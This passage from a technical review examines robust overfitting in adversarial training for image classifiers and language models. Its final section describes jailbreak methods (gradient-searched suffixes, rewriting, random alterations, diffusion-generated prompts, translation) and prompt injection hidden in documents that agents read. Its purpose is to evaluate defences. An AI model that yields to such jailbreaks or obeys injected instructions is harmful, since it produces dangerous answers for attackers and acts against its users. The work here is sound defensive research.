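The late decline in robust test accuracy shrinks from 9.2 points to almost nothing with 500,000 generated images, and further images add little for a network of this size. Adding generated images narrows the gap because it lowers robust training accuracy as well as raising final robust test accuracy.

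If test accuracy without generated images is 46.47%, the final gap can be at most 53.5 points, even with perfect training accuracy, so the figure of nearly 60 points that Wang and colleagues report can't be right. They plot training accuracy without giving figures, so the gap with a million generated images can't be calculated exactly, but it is at most 35.5 points.

Extra data also reverses the usual advice to stop training early. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs made no real difference to final AutoAttack accuracy, which stayed below 45%. With 20 million generated images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%.

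A small gap on generated images doesn't guarantee robustness on real ones. Gowal and colleagues trained one network on BigGAN images alone. Its robust accuracy was about 95% on new BigGAN images but 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set. When they trained on DDPM images instead, the difference between new generated images and the test set was only 5.7 points. Both sets of images were new to the network, so this difference isn't the robust generalisation gap, though they call it a generalisation gap.

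### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with

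$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The other two terms depend on image quality:

$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

E′ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Lower-quality images raise E′ and lower B′, so adding more of them reduces the loss less.

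The table shows a worked example for the best generator (FID 1.65). The last column gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, calculated from the loss using Bartoldson and colleagues' conversion. This accuracy is usually about a percentage point higher than AutoAttack accuracy.

| | A/N^α | B′/D^β | E′ | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters and images | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.750 | 69.5% |
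| Twice the parameters | 0.068 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 0.738 | 70.4% |
| Twice the images | 0.080 | 0.093 | 0.561 | 0.734 | 70.7% |
| No limit on either | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| No limit, perfect images (FID of 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

Doubling either quantity doubles the computation and gains about a point. Halving the data term would take about 20 times as many images. The often quoted limit of 90% also assumes a perfect image generator. With the best generator in the study, the same formula levels off near 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted an alternative formula to the same experiments, and it has a limit of about 87% even with perfect images. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

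The law was more useful for choosing how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between network size and data. It implied that earlier networks were too large for their amount of training data. A network with less than a third of the previous record holder's parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. The largest run used 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, both outside the fitted range, and reached 73.71%. The law predicts about 73.6% under PGD for this run, a slight underestimate.

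In the runs behind the law, the network was trained on almost every image only once. It couldn't memorise them, and each batch was in effect a test on unseen generated images. The robust generalisation gap should therefore have been close to zero, although Bartoldson and colleagues didn't report it. Robust test accuracy was still far from 100%. With enough data, then, the gap can nearly disappear while the network remains much less robust than a person. At that point, the network's size and the quality of the images limit its robustness.

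### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Some of the remaining errors are a fault of the test. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 is meant to be too small to change what an image shows, but it sometimes changes the content of images that are only 32 by 32 pixels. AutoAttack fooled the 73.71% network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify those 2,629. Assuming they would get all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy over the whole test set was 90.46%.

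The attack caused only some of the human errors. The three people were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, but still got roughly one in nine wrong. The attack therefore accounts for errors on about 6.6% of the test set.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of four raters (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look like a different class, and most people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed nothing recognisable. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

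The three people belonged to the research team, so a larger independent study would be worthwhile. The close match between the human figure of 90.46% and the law's limit of 89.8% may be partly luck, since the limit depends on which formula is used. The attacks targeted the network, so the human figure doesn't measure how people would do against attacks designed for them.

Invalid images can explain only a small part of the robust generalisation gap. Attacks on training images can produce them too, and a network with nearly 100% robust training accuracy must have memorised their labels, which doesn't help it classify new images. If invalid images were about as common in training as in testing, they could account for about 7 points of a 50-point gap. They are probably less common for ordinary adversarially trained networks, because an attack can fool these networks with less convincing changes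 to an image.

Robust networks also do not reliably classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, as expected, because each choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks, which agreed with people on 67.3% of judgements, whereas people agreed with each other on 81.3%.

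### Data, scale or architecture?

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 between 2020 and 2024 came from data. The table shows successive best results for robust accuracy with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, excluding methods that used real images from outside CIFAR-10.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | None | 57.14% |
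| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million, DDPM | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million, EDM | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million, three generators | 73.71% |

The first three rows use the same architecture, so the 13.6-point rise across them came from generated images and the longer training they make worthwhile. In the last step, the network grew and the number of training samples, counting repeats, rose from about 100 million in 2023 to 500 million in 2024. For equally good images, the scaling law predicts a gain of 2.5 points from the additional samples and 0.3 from the larger network, close to the actual gain of 3.0.

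Generated data has mattered much less on ImageNet, which already has over a million training images. Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images and trained for 200 epochs with a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy rose from 44.44% to 45.30% for a ResNet-152 and from 42.57% to 42.75% for a ResNet-50. The most robust ImageNet network in Reznik and colleagues' 2026 study was Swin-L, with 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. It beat their ResNet-101 by 20 points, but the two networks differ in size, architecture and training recipe, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

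## Which changes to the training procedure narrow the gap?

Several changes to the training procedure narrow the robust generalisation gap without extra images, but some do so mainly by making the network fit its training images less closely. Using labels softened by a suitable teacher network is among the changes best supported by evidence for raising robust test accuracy. Many others mostly prevent the decline in robust test accuracy late in training, which early stopping also avoids.

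### A smaller gap without better robustness

A method called S2O can have either effect, depending on how strongly it is applied. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a PAC-Bayesian bound, as Xu and Zhang do. Earlier bounds of this kind for robust networks assumed that the random variations in different weights are independent. Jin and colleagues allow them to be correlated, and their bound is lowest when the correlations are zero.

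The method estimates these correlations from the inputs to the network's last layer. For each batch, it averages the products of every pair of inputs, inverts the resulting matrix and rescales it so that the diagonal entries are 1. If A is the result, training minimises

$$J + \alpha\left(\|A_{\text{clean}}\|_F^2 + \|A_{\text{attacked}}\|_F^2\right)$$

where J is the usual adversarial loss, α sets the strength of the penalty and ‖A‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of A. With only two inputs and a correlation of c between them, this sum is 2 + 2c², so reducing c from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers it from 3.28 to 2.08. The penalty is a rough substitute for the quantities in the bound, since it uses only one of the two factors in the estimated correlations and ignores every layer but the last.

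The table shows the effect of α for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

| α | Clean | Robust training, PGD | Robust test, PGD | Gap in points | AutoAttack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain PGD training) | 82.41% | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 83.22% | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.65% | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.43% | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 | 47.8% |
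| 0.3 | 82.89% | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 82.54% | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

Setting α to 0.4 narrows the gap by 4.07 points, but 3.92 of those come from lower robust training accuracy. Robust test accuracy barely changes under PGD and falls slightly under AutoAttack. Setting α to 0.1 narrows the gap by 3.17 points, of which 2.34 come from higher robust test accuracy, and AutoAttack accuracy rises by 1.2 points. The network with the smallest gap has the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the six.

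These networks probably come from an early checkpoint, because a ResNet-18 usually exceeds 80% robust training accuracy by the end of a 200-epoch run. The table therefore can't show whether S2O prevents the late decline. S2O adds 19% to training time, or 10% if the penalty uses only attacked images. The faster version has almost the same PGD accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower.

### Softer labels

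An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1, so a network can always lower its loss by becoming more confident about its training images. Label smoothing lowers this target, for example to 0.9, and shares the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.9. Label smoothing needs no extra computation, but Stutz and colleagues found that it improves robust test loss more than robust accuracy.

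Label smoothing softens the label of a clear picture as much as that of an ambiguous one, whereas self-distillation softens each label separately, using the predictions of an earlier network of the same design. *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening* (2021) combines self-distillation with weight averaging and reports higher clean and robust accuracy. The main drawback is having to train the earlier network. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* found that a teacher network saved at its best checkpoint reduced the student's robust overfitting, while one saved at the end of training made it worse.

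SGLR refines the labels during training, so it doesn't need a separate teacher. Luo and colleagues tested it alongside adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) on several architectures. The table gives SGLR's result minus AWP's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | +3.1 | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | +4.8 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
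| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | +3.8 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception-V3 | +3.9 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| ImageNet | WRN-28-10 | −0.8 | −0.6 | +6.9 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +0.8 |

SGLR has a wider gap than AWP in every row, but it is about as robust on test images and clearly more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, SGLR does slightly better than AWP with the transformer and slightly worse with the convolutional network, though differences this small may be due to chance.

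### Why a more robust teacher can fail

Adversarial distillation trains a student to match a robust teacher's predicted probabilities on attacked images. The teacher is often a much larger network. Training it takes additional compute, and the method also needs a teacher prediction for every training image.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compared two teachers under five distillation methods. One was Gowal and colleagues' highly robust WRN-70-16, trained with 100 million generated images. The other was a 34-layer Wide ResNet whose predictions were much less confident on images that students struggle to learn. Each row of the table averages the five methods' results at the end of training.

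| Teacher | Clean | Robust training | Robust test, PGD | Gap in points | Late decline in points | AutoAttack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 84.33% | 95.66% | 42.46% | 53.20 | 7.23 | 40.68% |
| Uncertain | 85.10% | 83.10% | 54.97% | 28.13 | 0.53 | 50.59% |

(The robust training accuracies are the PGD test accuracies plus the gaps.)

The uncertain teacher narrows the gap by 25 points, half from lower robust accuracy on training images and half from higher robust accuracy on test images. Besides preventing the late decline, it raises peak robust accuracy. Adding the decline back to the final accuracy gives a peak of about 55.5% with the uncertain teacher and 49.7% with the confident one. AutoAttack results are available only for the end of training, but their average of 50.59% is already higher than the 47% to 48% that other studies report for plain PGD training at its best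 checkpoint.

The paper attributes the difference to the CIFAR-10 images that small networks never learn to classify robustly. A large teacher may recognise such an image from features that the student can't represent, and the student can then match the teacher's confident label only by memorising the image.

A simplified model shows how this happens. The student can detect one robust feature but is blind to another, and a few training examples contain only the feature that it can't detect. If z is the student's score for the correct label and p is the probability that the teacher gives that label, the gradient of the loss with respect to z is

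$$\sigma(z) - p$$

where σ converts the score into a probability. On an example it can't interpret, the student starts with z near 0, so σ(z) is 0.5. A teacher that also says 0.5 produces a gradient of zero, and the student has no reason to change. A teacher that says 0.99 produces a gradient of −0.49, which keeps raising the score until the student fits the example through its random noise.

The paper proves that this memorised noise lets an attacker overpower the feature that the student learned, so the robust test error is at least about 50% even on examples with the learnable feature. With an uncertain teacher, the error approaches zero. Plain adversarial training behaves like distillation from a confident teacher, because its labels are always certain. In this model, plain adversarial training succeeds only when every training example contains the learnable feature.

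As in Li and Li's proof, the attacker can change the noise at test time but not during training. The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 offer some independent support. Replacing up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones increased robust overfitting under plain training and under the confident teacher, while robust test accuracy stayed stable under the uncertain teacher.

The paper turns the result into a test for choosing a teacher. It measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of each teacher's predictions on attacked versions of the training images that an adversarially trained network still gets wrong at its best checkpoint. The two teachers in the table had entropies of 0.059 and 1.882, where complete uncertainty among ten classes would be 2.303. Across a wider set of public models, the student's robustness was positively correlated with the teacher's entropy and negatively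 correlated with the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy.

An uncertain teacher may also give softer labels on all the other images, so the correlation doesn't prove that the unlearnable ones matter most. A good check would be to soften a confident teacher's predictions on only the unlearnable images. The theory also implies that the right teacher depends on the student's architecture, because the architecture affects which images are unlearnable.

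### Averaging weights and varying the images

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights θ̄ move slightly towards the current weights θ after each update:

$$\bar\theta \;\leftarrow\; \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ at 0.999, the copy is roughly an average of the weights over the last 1,000 updates, or about 2.6 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Researchers then test the copy instead of the original. The method needs memory for the second set of weights but almost no extra computation.

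Averaging does little for a run that is already overfitting, because the networks it combines are getting steadily worse. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* argues that averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady from one update to the next. Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, can provide that stability. The paper found that combining augmentation with averaging raised robust accuracy substantially, even though Rice and colleagues had found no clear benefit from augmentation without averaging beyond that of early stopping. The augmentations that worked best assembled an image from pieces of several others, while Mixup was less effective.

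Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argue that well-designed augmentation can help even without averaging. They distinguish an augmentation's diversity (how varied the altered images are) from its hardness (how difficult they are to classify). More diversity tends to improve both clean and robust accuracy. More hardness improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and too much lowers both.

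### One treatment for three kinds of overfitting

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, argue that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting share a cause. In each case, the network suddenly becomes confident about a group of training images and then rarely forgets them.

Their first evidence comes from ordinary training on CIFAR-10. After the first learning-rate drop, the share of training images that were easy, meaning their loss was below 0.2, rose by about 20%. Removing all the easy images from the rest of training lowered the final test error from 4.84% to 4.63%. Removing only those that had become easy after the drop lowered it to 4.42%, while removing only those that were already easy raised it to 5.57%. The newly easy images also stayed memorised, as their loss rose by only 0.01 after they were removed.

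Similarly, in adversarial training, a network that becomes confident about an attacked image usually becomes confident about the clean version too, even without training on it. The method, Distraction Over-Memorization (DOM), therefore checks the loss on clean images. For multi-step training on CIFAR-10, it acts after epoch 100 on any image with a clean loss below 1.5. One version leaves these images out of the update, and the other augments them, trying up to twice to raise the loss back above the threshold. Either version adds only a few forward passes to ten-step PGD.

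The table gives robust test accuracy for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. RandAugment applies randomly chosen transformations, and AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image.

| Training | Best PGD | Best AutoAttack | Final PGD | Final AutoAttack | Final clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 52.33% | 48.02% | 45.16% | 42.70% | 83.59% |
| DOM, removal | 55.48% | 42.87% | 52.52% | 32.90% | 80.66% |
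| AugMix | 52.76% | 47.91% | 47.71% | 44.71% | 84.07% |
| DOM with AugMix | 53.54% | 47.98% | 49.31% | 45.51% | 84.15% |
| RandAugment | 52.73% | 48.39% | 47.84% | 44.27% | 82.40% |
| DOM with RandAugment | 52.83% | 48.41% | 50.39% | 46.62% | 83.74% |

Lin and colleagues write that both versions eliminate robust overfitting under PGD. Under AutoAttack, however, removing images lowers the best accuracy by 5 points and almost doubles the late decline. This result also weakens Yu and colleagues' finding that robust overfitting disappears when low-loss images are removed, if they measured overfitting with PGD alone.

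Augmenting the memorised images is more successful. With RandAugment, DOM reduces the late decline in AutoAttack accuracy from 5.3 to 1.8 points, but its best accuracy is no higher than that of RandAugment alone, and less than half a point above plain training. Some earlier remedies raised the best AutoAttack accuracy by more. In their own papers, relabelling, temporal ensembling and Yu and colleagues' weight perturbation improved it by 1.7 to 2.9 points. Lin and colleagues don't report robust training accuracy in their comparisons of DOM, so its effect on the gap is unknown.

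DOM also prevented catastrophic overfitting in most of the experiments with one-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, plain one-step training ended with no robust accuracy, while DOM with RandAugment reached 42.53% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, DOM reached 21.38% with RandAugment but zero with AugMix.

DOM helps with three problems, but that doesn't show that they have the same cause, especially as its loss threshold differs between them. For one-step training on CIFAR-100, DOM treats any image with a loss below 4.6 as memorised. A loss of 4.6 means that the network gives the correct label a probability of 1%, the same as guessing among 100 classes. At that threshold, DOM changes nearly every image on which the network does better than chance.

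You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, change the loss instead. Their method is also meant mainly for fast, one-step training. If f is the network's list of output scores on the clean image and Δ is the change that the attack causes, they minimise

$$L(f) + \Delta\cdot\nabla_f L(f) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

The sum of the three terms can never be lower than the loss on the attacked image. Suppose a two-class network has scores of 2.2 and 0, with the first class correct, and an attack changes them to 1.2 and 1. The loss on the attacked image is 0.60, while the three terms add up to 0.11 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.81. The last term penalises any change in the scores, much as TRADES penalises any change in the predicted probabilities. You and Lee report that the method makes several one-step methods more robust without much extra training time, and they attribute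 the improvement to a smoother loss. A smoother loss can also make attacks less effective without making the network more robust, so AutoAttack is an important check here too.

### Which remedies add to one another

Many of these changes affect different parts of training, so they can be combined. Jin and colleagues added S2O to several existing methods and tested the resulting models with AutoAttack, using an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

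| Existing method | Network | Dataset | Without S2O | With S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| TRADES and AWP | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| TRADES and AWP | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| TRADES and AWP | WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100 | 28.5% | 29.9% |
| Plain PGD | ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | 48.33% | 48.97% |
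| Plain PGD | DeiT-S | CIFAR-10 | 47.26% | 48.36% |

AWP adds over 3 points to TRADES on CIFAR-10 with either network. S2O usually adds about one more point, but it slightly lowers AutoAttack accuracy when the Wide ResNet already uses AWP. PGD accuracy rises by 1.5 points there, so testing with PGD alone would have wrongly suggested that S2O helped. S2O also slightly improves a method for training against attacks in several norms.

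The two vision transformers gain about as much on CIFAR-10 as the convolutional networks do. Their gains look larger on Imagenette, at 2.2 and 3.4 points, but every accuracy reported there is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images. Each accuracy would then have a standard error of about 2 points.

HICAT, the method of Luo and colleagues, beat AWP under AutoAttack on every architecture they tried, by margins from 1.1 points on VGG-16 to 4.0 points on ViT-B/16. For each training image, HICAT also finds a perturbation that makes the network more confident in the correct label. It subtracts the part of the resulting scores that seems to come from a misleading background, then trains the network to give similar predictions on the attacked image. This requires a second attack on every image and an already trained robust network to locate the background.

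Adding 50,000 generated images to the training data also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, from 54.56% to 58.11% with HICAT and from 52.07% to 53.77% with SGLR. But SGLR's gap widened from 9.38 to 11.25 points, so a change to training can improve robustness while widening the gap.

Luo and colleagues also write that HICAT with 200,000 generated images reaches 62.17%, nearly matching the 62.20% they give for Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16. However, the published accuracy of that network is 66.10%, about four points higher than HICAT's, though HICAT used far fewer images and a much shorter training run.

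## Does the gap appear when language models are adversarially trained?

Adversarially trained language models often resist one kind of attack but fail against another, so they clearly have an unseen-attack gap. Whether they also have a large robust generalisation gap is unknown, because the main studies report results for attacks on new prompts but not on the training prompts.

### What changes when the input is text

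Someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt, translate it or add to it, and no norm limits the size of the change. The attack, which researchers call a jailbreak, succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that training should teach an image classifier to give the same answer before and after an attack, but should teach a language model to avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt. Prompts therefore matter mainly as triggers for harmful answers, and an attack doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original prompt.

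The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A model can score zero by refusing everything, so researchers also test whether it still answers harmless prompts. Another language model usually judges which answers are harmful, and the choice of judge affects the result. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of seven released models depended on how success was measured.

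### Continuous adversarial training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't change a token slightly. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences, so searching for the worst one at every training step is very slow.

Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings instead. Embeddings are ordinary numbers with gradients, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. In the version that Hu and colleagues use, the objective is

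$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda K$$

where x is the embedded prompt, δ the perturbation, y a harmful answer and r a refusal. The attack makes the harmful answer more likely relative to the refusal, and training does the opposite. The term K penalises changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

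Perturbed embeddings generally don't match any real text, so it isn't obvious that training on them should help against real prompts. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that perturbing the input text made models more robust, while perturbing embeddings improved generalisation more.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why the method works, based on a simplified transformer. Each prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem and one new case, and the model has to infer the rule from the examples. This is in-context learning, which means learning from the prompt without any change to the weights. During training, the attacker can move the embedding of every example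 by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ. Fu and Wang prove that the loss under the test attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how much it stretches its inputs in different directions. The smallest is σ_min. If there are ten singular values, all equal to 1, the sum divided by the denominator is 10 with no perturbation in training, 5 when ε is 1 and 0.6 when ε is 2. Training with a larger perturbation of the embeddings therefore lowers the bound on the loss from attacks on the input.

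This bound doesn't limit the robust generalisation gap, although Fu and Wang call it a robust generalisation bound. Their training objective averages over all possible regression problems, so the model has no finite training set to overfit. The bound concerns transfer from one kind of attack to another, which is closer to the unseen-attack gap. It also treats the singular values as given, although training determines them and they may depend on ε.

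The bound suggests that very large and very small singular values are both harmful. Fu and Wang therefore penalise the variance of the singular values, and call the resulting method ER-CAT. They tested it on six language models with six attacks. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the six attacks, and how often a judge preferred each model's ordinary answers to those of a reference model.

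| Model | Success, original | Success, continuous | Success, ER-CAT | Preferred, continuous | Preferred, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
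| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous training clearly makes all six models more robust to attacks on real text. The evidence for ER-CAT's new penalty is weaker. ER-CAT gives much better ordinary answers with Vicuna and Mistral, and more robustness with Llama-2 and Qwen, but it is worse on both measures with Llama-3.1 and Gemma. It also put a weight of 0.1 on the adversarial loss, compared with 0.5 for the standard method. The smaller weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral answered better and resisted attacks slightly less well. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 produced no steady trend. The main experiments kept ε fixed at 0.05, so they didn't test the central prediction that larger perturbations in training give more robustness.

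### The distribution gap

Hu and colleagues argue that continuous adversarial training solves only half of the problem, because it finds bad perturbations around each training prompt, but those prompts cover a small part of what people can write. A model may resist an optimised attack and still answer the same request when it is put in the past tense or in another language. They attribute this partly to the variety of natural language and partly to the large number of examples that robust learning needs, citing Schmidt and colleagues for the latter.

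Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), resembles the use of generated images on CIFAR-10. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, whereas most language models only continue a text from left to right. The diffusion model can therefore take a harmful answer and generate prompts that might have led to it. For each type of harmful request in the training set, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts.

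They also prove that the average robust loss on real prompts differs from the average on generated prompts by at most 2Mκ, where M is the largest possible size of the loss and κ measures how far the generator's distribution is from the real one. The theorem assumes a limit on κ. It applies to the generator's whole output, so it doesn't cover the error from training on only 16 selected prompts per request.

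The tests used 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Suffix" uses gradients to search for text to add to the request, "rewriting" uses another language model to rephrase the request, and "random" tries many small random alterations. "Plain" repeats the unaltered request 1,000 times, and "generated" uses prompts from a diffusion model. "Any" counts a request if at least one attack succeeds. The last column is the score on XSTest, which checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless prompts. MixAT, an earlier method, trains on attacks in both text and embeddings.

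| Model | Training | Suffix | Rewriting | Random | Plain | Generated | Any | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama3-8B | Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama3-8B | Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
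| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Continuous | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

After continuous training, Llama3-8B resists most of the attacks but gives a harmful answer to 88 of the 100 requests when a diffusion model generates the prompts, which is a very large unseen-attack gap. Training on generated prompts without perturbing their embeddings has the opposite weakness, since random alterations still succeed 88% of the time. DAT combines the two methods and resists the full set of attacks much better.

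But DAT trained on prompts from the same sampling method, so generated prompts aren't an unseen attack for it. Against the other four attacks, DAT on Llama3-8B is about as robust as continuous training, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the attack it trained on. Gowal and colleagues' BigGAN experiment is a reason for caution, since robustness on generated images carried over poorly to real ones. The comparison also leaves out translated and past-tense prompts, the failures Hu and colleagues set out to explain. Testing DAT on those would be the most useful next step.

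The experiments that vary the number of prompts are more convincing evidence about data. With one generated prompt per request, generated attacks succeeded 54% of the time, and with 16 they succeeded 22% of the time. XSTest scores stayed near 40 throughout. The choice of prompts also mattered, since training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts left a success rate of 61%, worse than training on a single effective one.

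### Transfer to other attacks

Other studies find anything from almost no loss to complete failure when the attack changes. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. When its training included only plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% after training on three families of attack. The continuously trained models in the table also look very robust without the generated prompts, so a high average may only mean that the test left out an attack that would succeed.

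*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model by trial and error to rewrite harmful requests, and another to refuse the rewrites. The attacking model starts without examples of known jailbreaks. The average harmfulness score fell by 43.2% across five families of attack that the defender hadn't trained on. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family did not generalise in this way.

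But the improvement was uneven. Harmfulness fell by only 20% to 28% under an attack that keeps adapting to the model's refusals. On one of the two benchmarks, translated prompts became slightly more effective, with the score rising from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender's score on a test of conversation quality also dropped, from 7.42 to 5.50.

The strength of the training attack matters for text as it does for images. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against an earlier defence trained on fixed, simple injections. Chen and colleagues instead searched for strong injections during training, which alone reduced attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5. Combined with a new loss, this cut one adaptive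 attack's success rate from 78.8% to 8.8%, with 800 attempts allowed per task.

### Does a larger model transfer better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, provide the most systematic evidence on the effect of model size. They worked mostly with language models turned into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. An attack succeeds when it changes a correct label to a wrong one. The Pythia models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and the adversarially trained Qwen2.5 models had between 0.5 and 7 billion. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 more examples and then trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked ones. The main attack used in training adds ten tokens to the end of the text.

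Size alone didn't reliably make models more robust before adversarial training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* also found that size didn't predict robustness among its seven models. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

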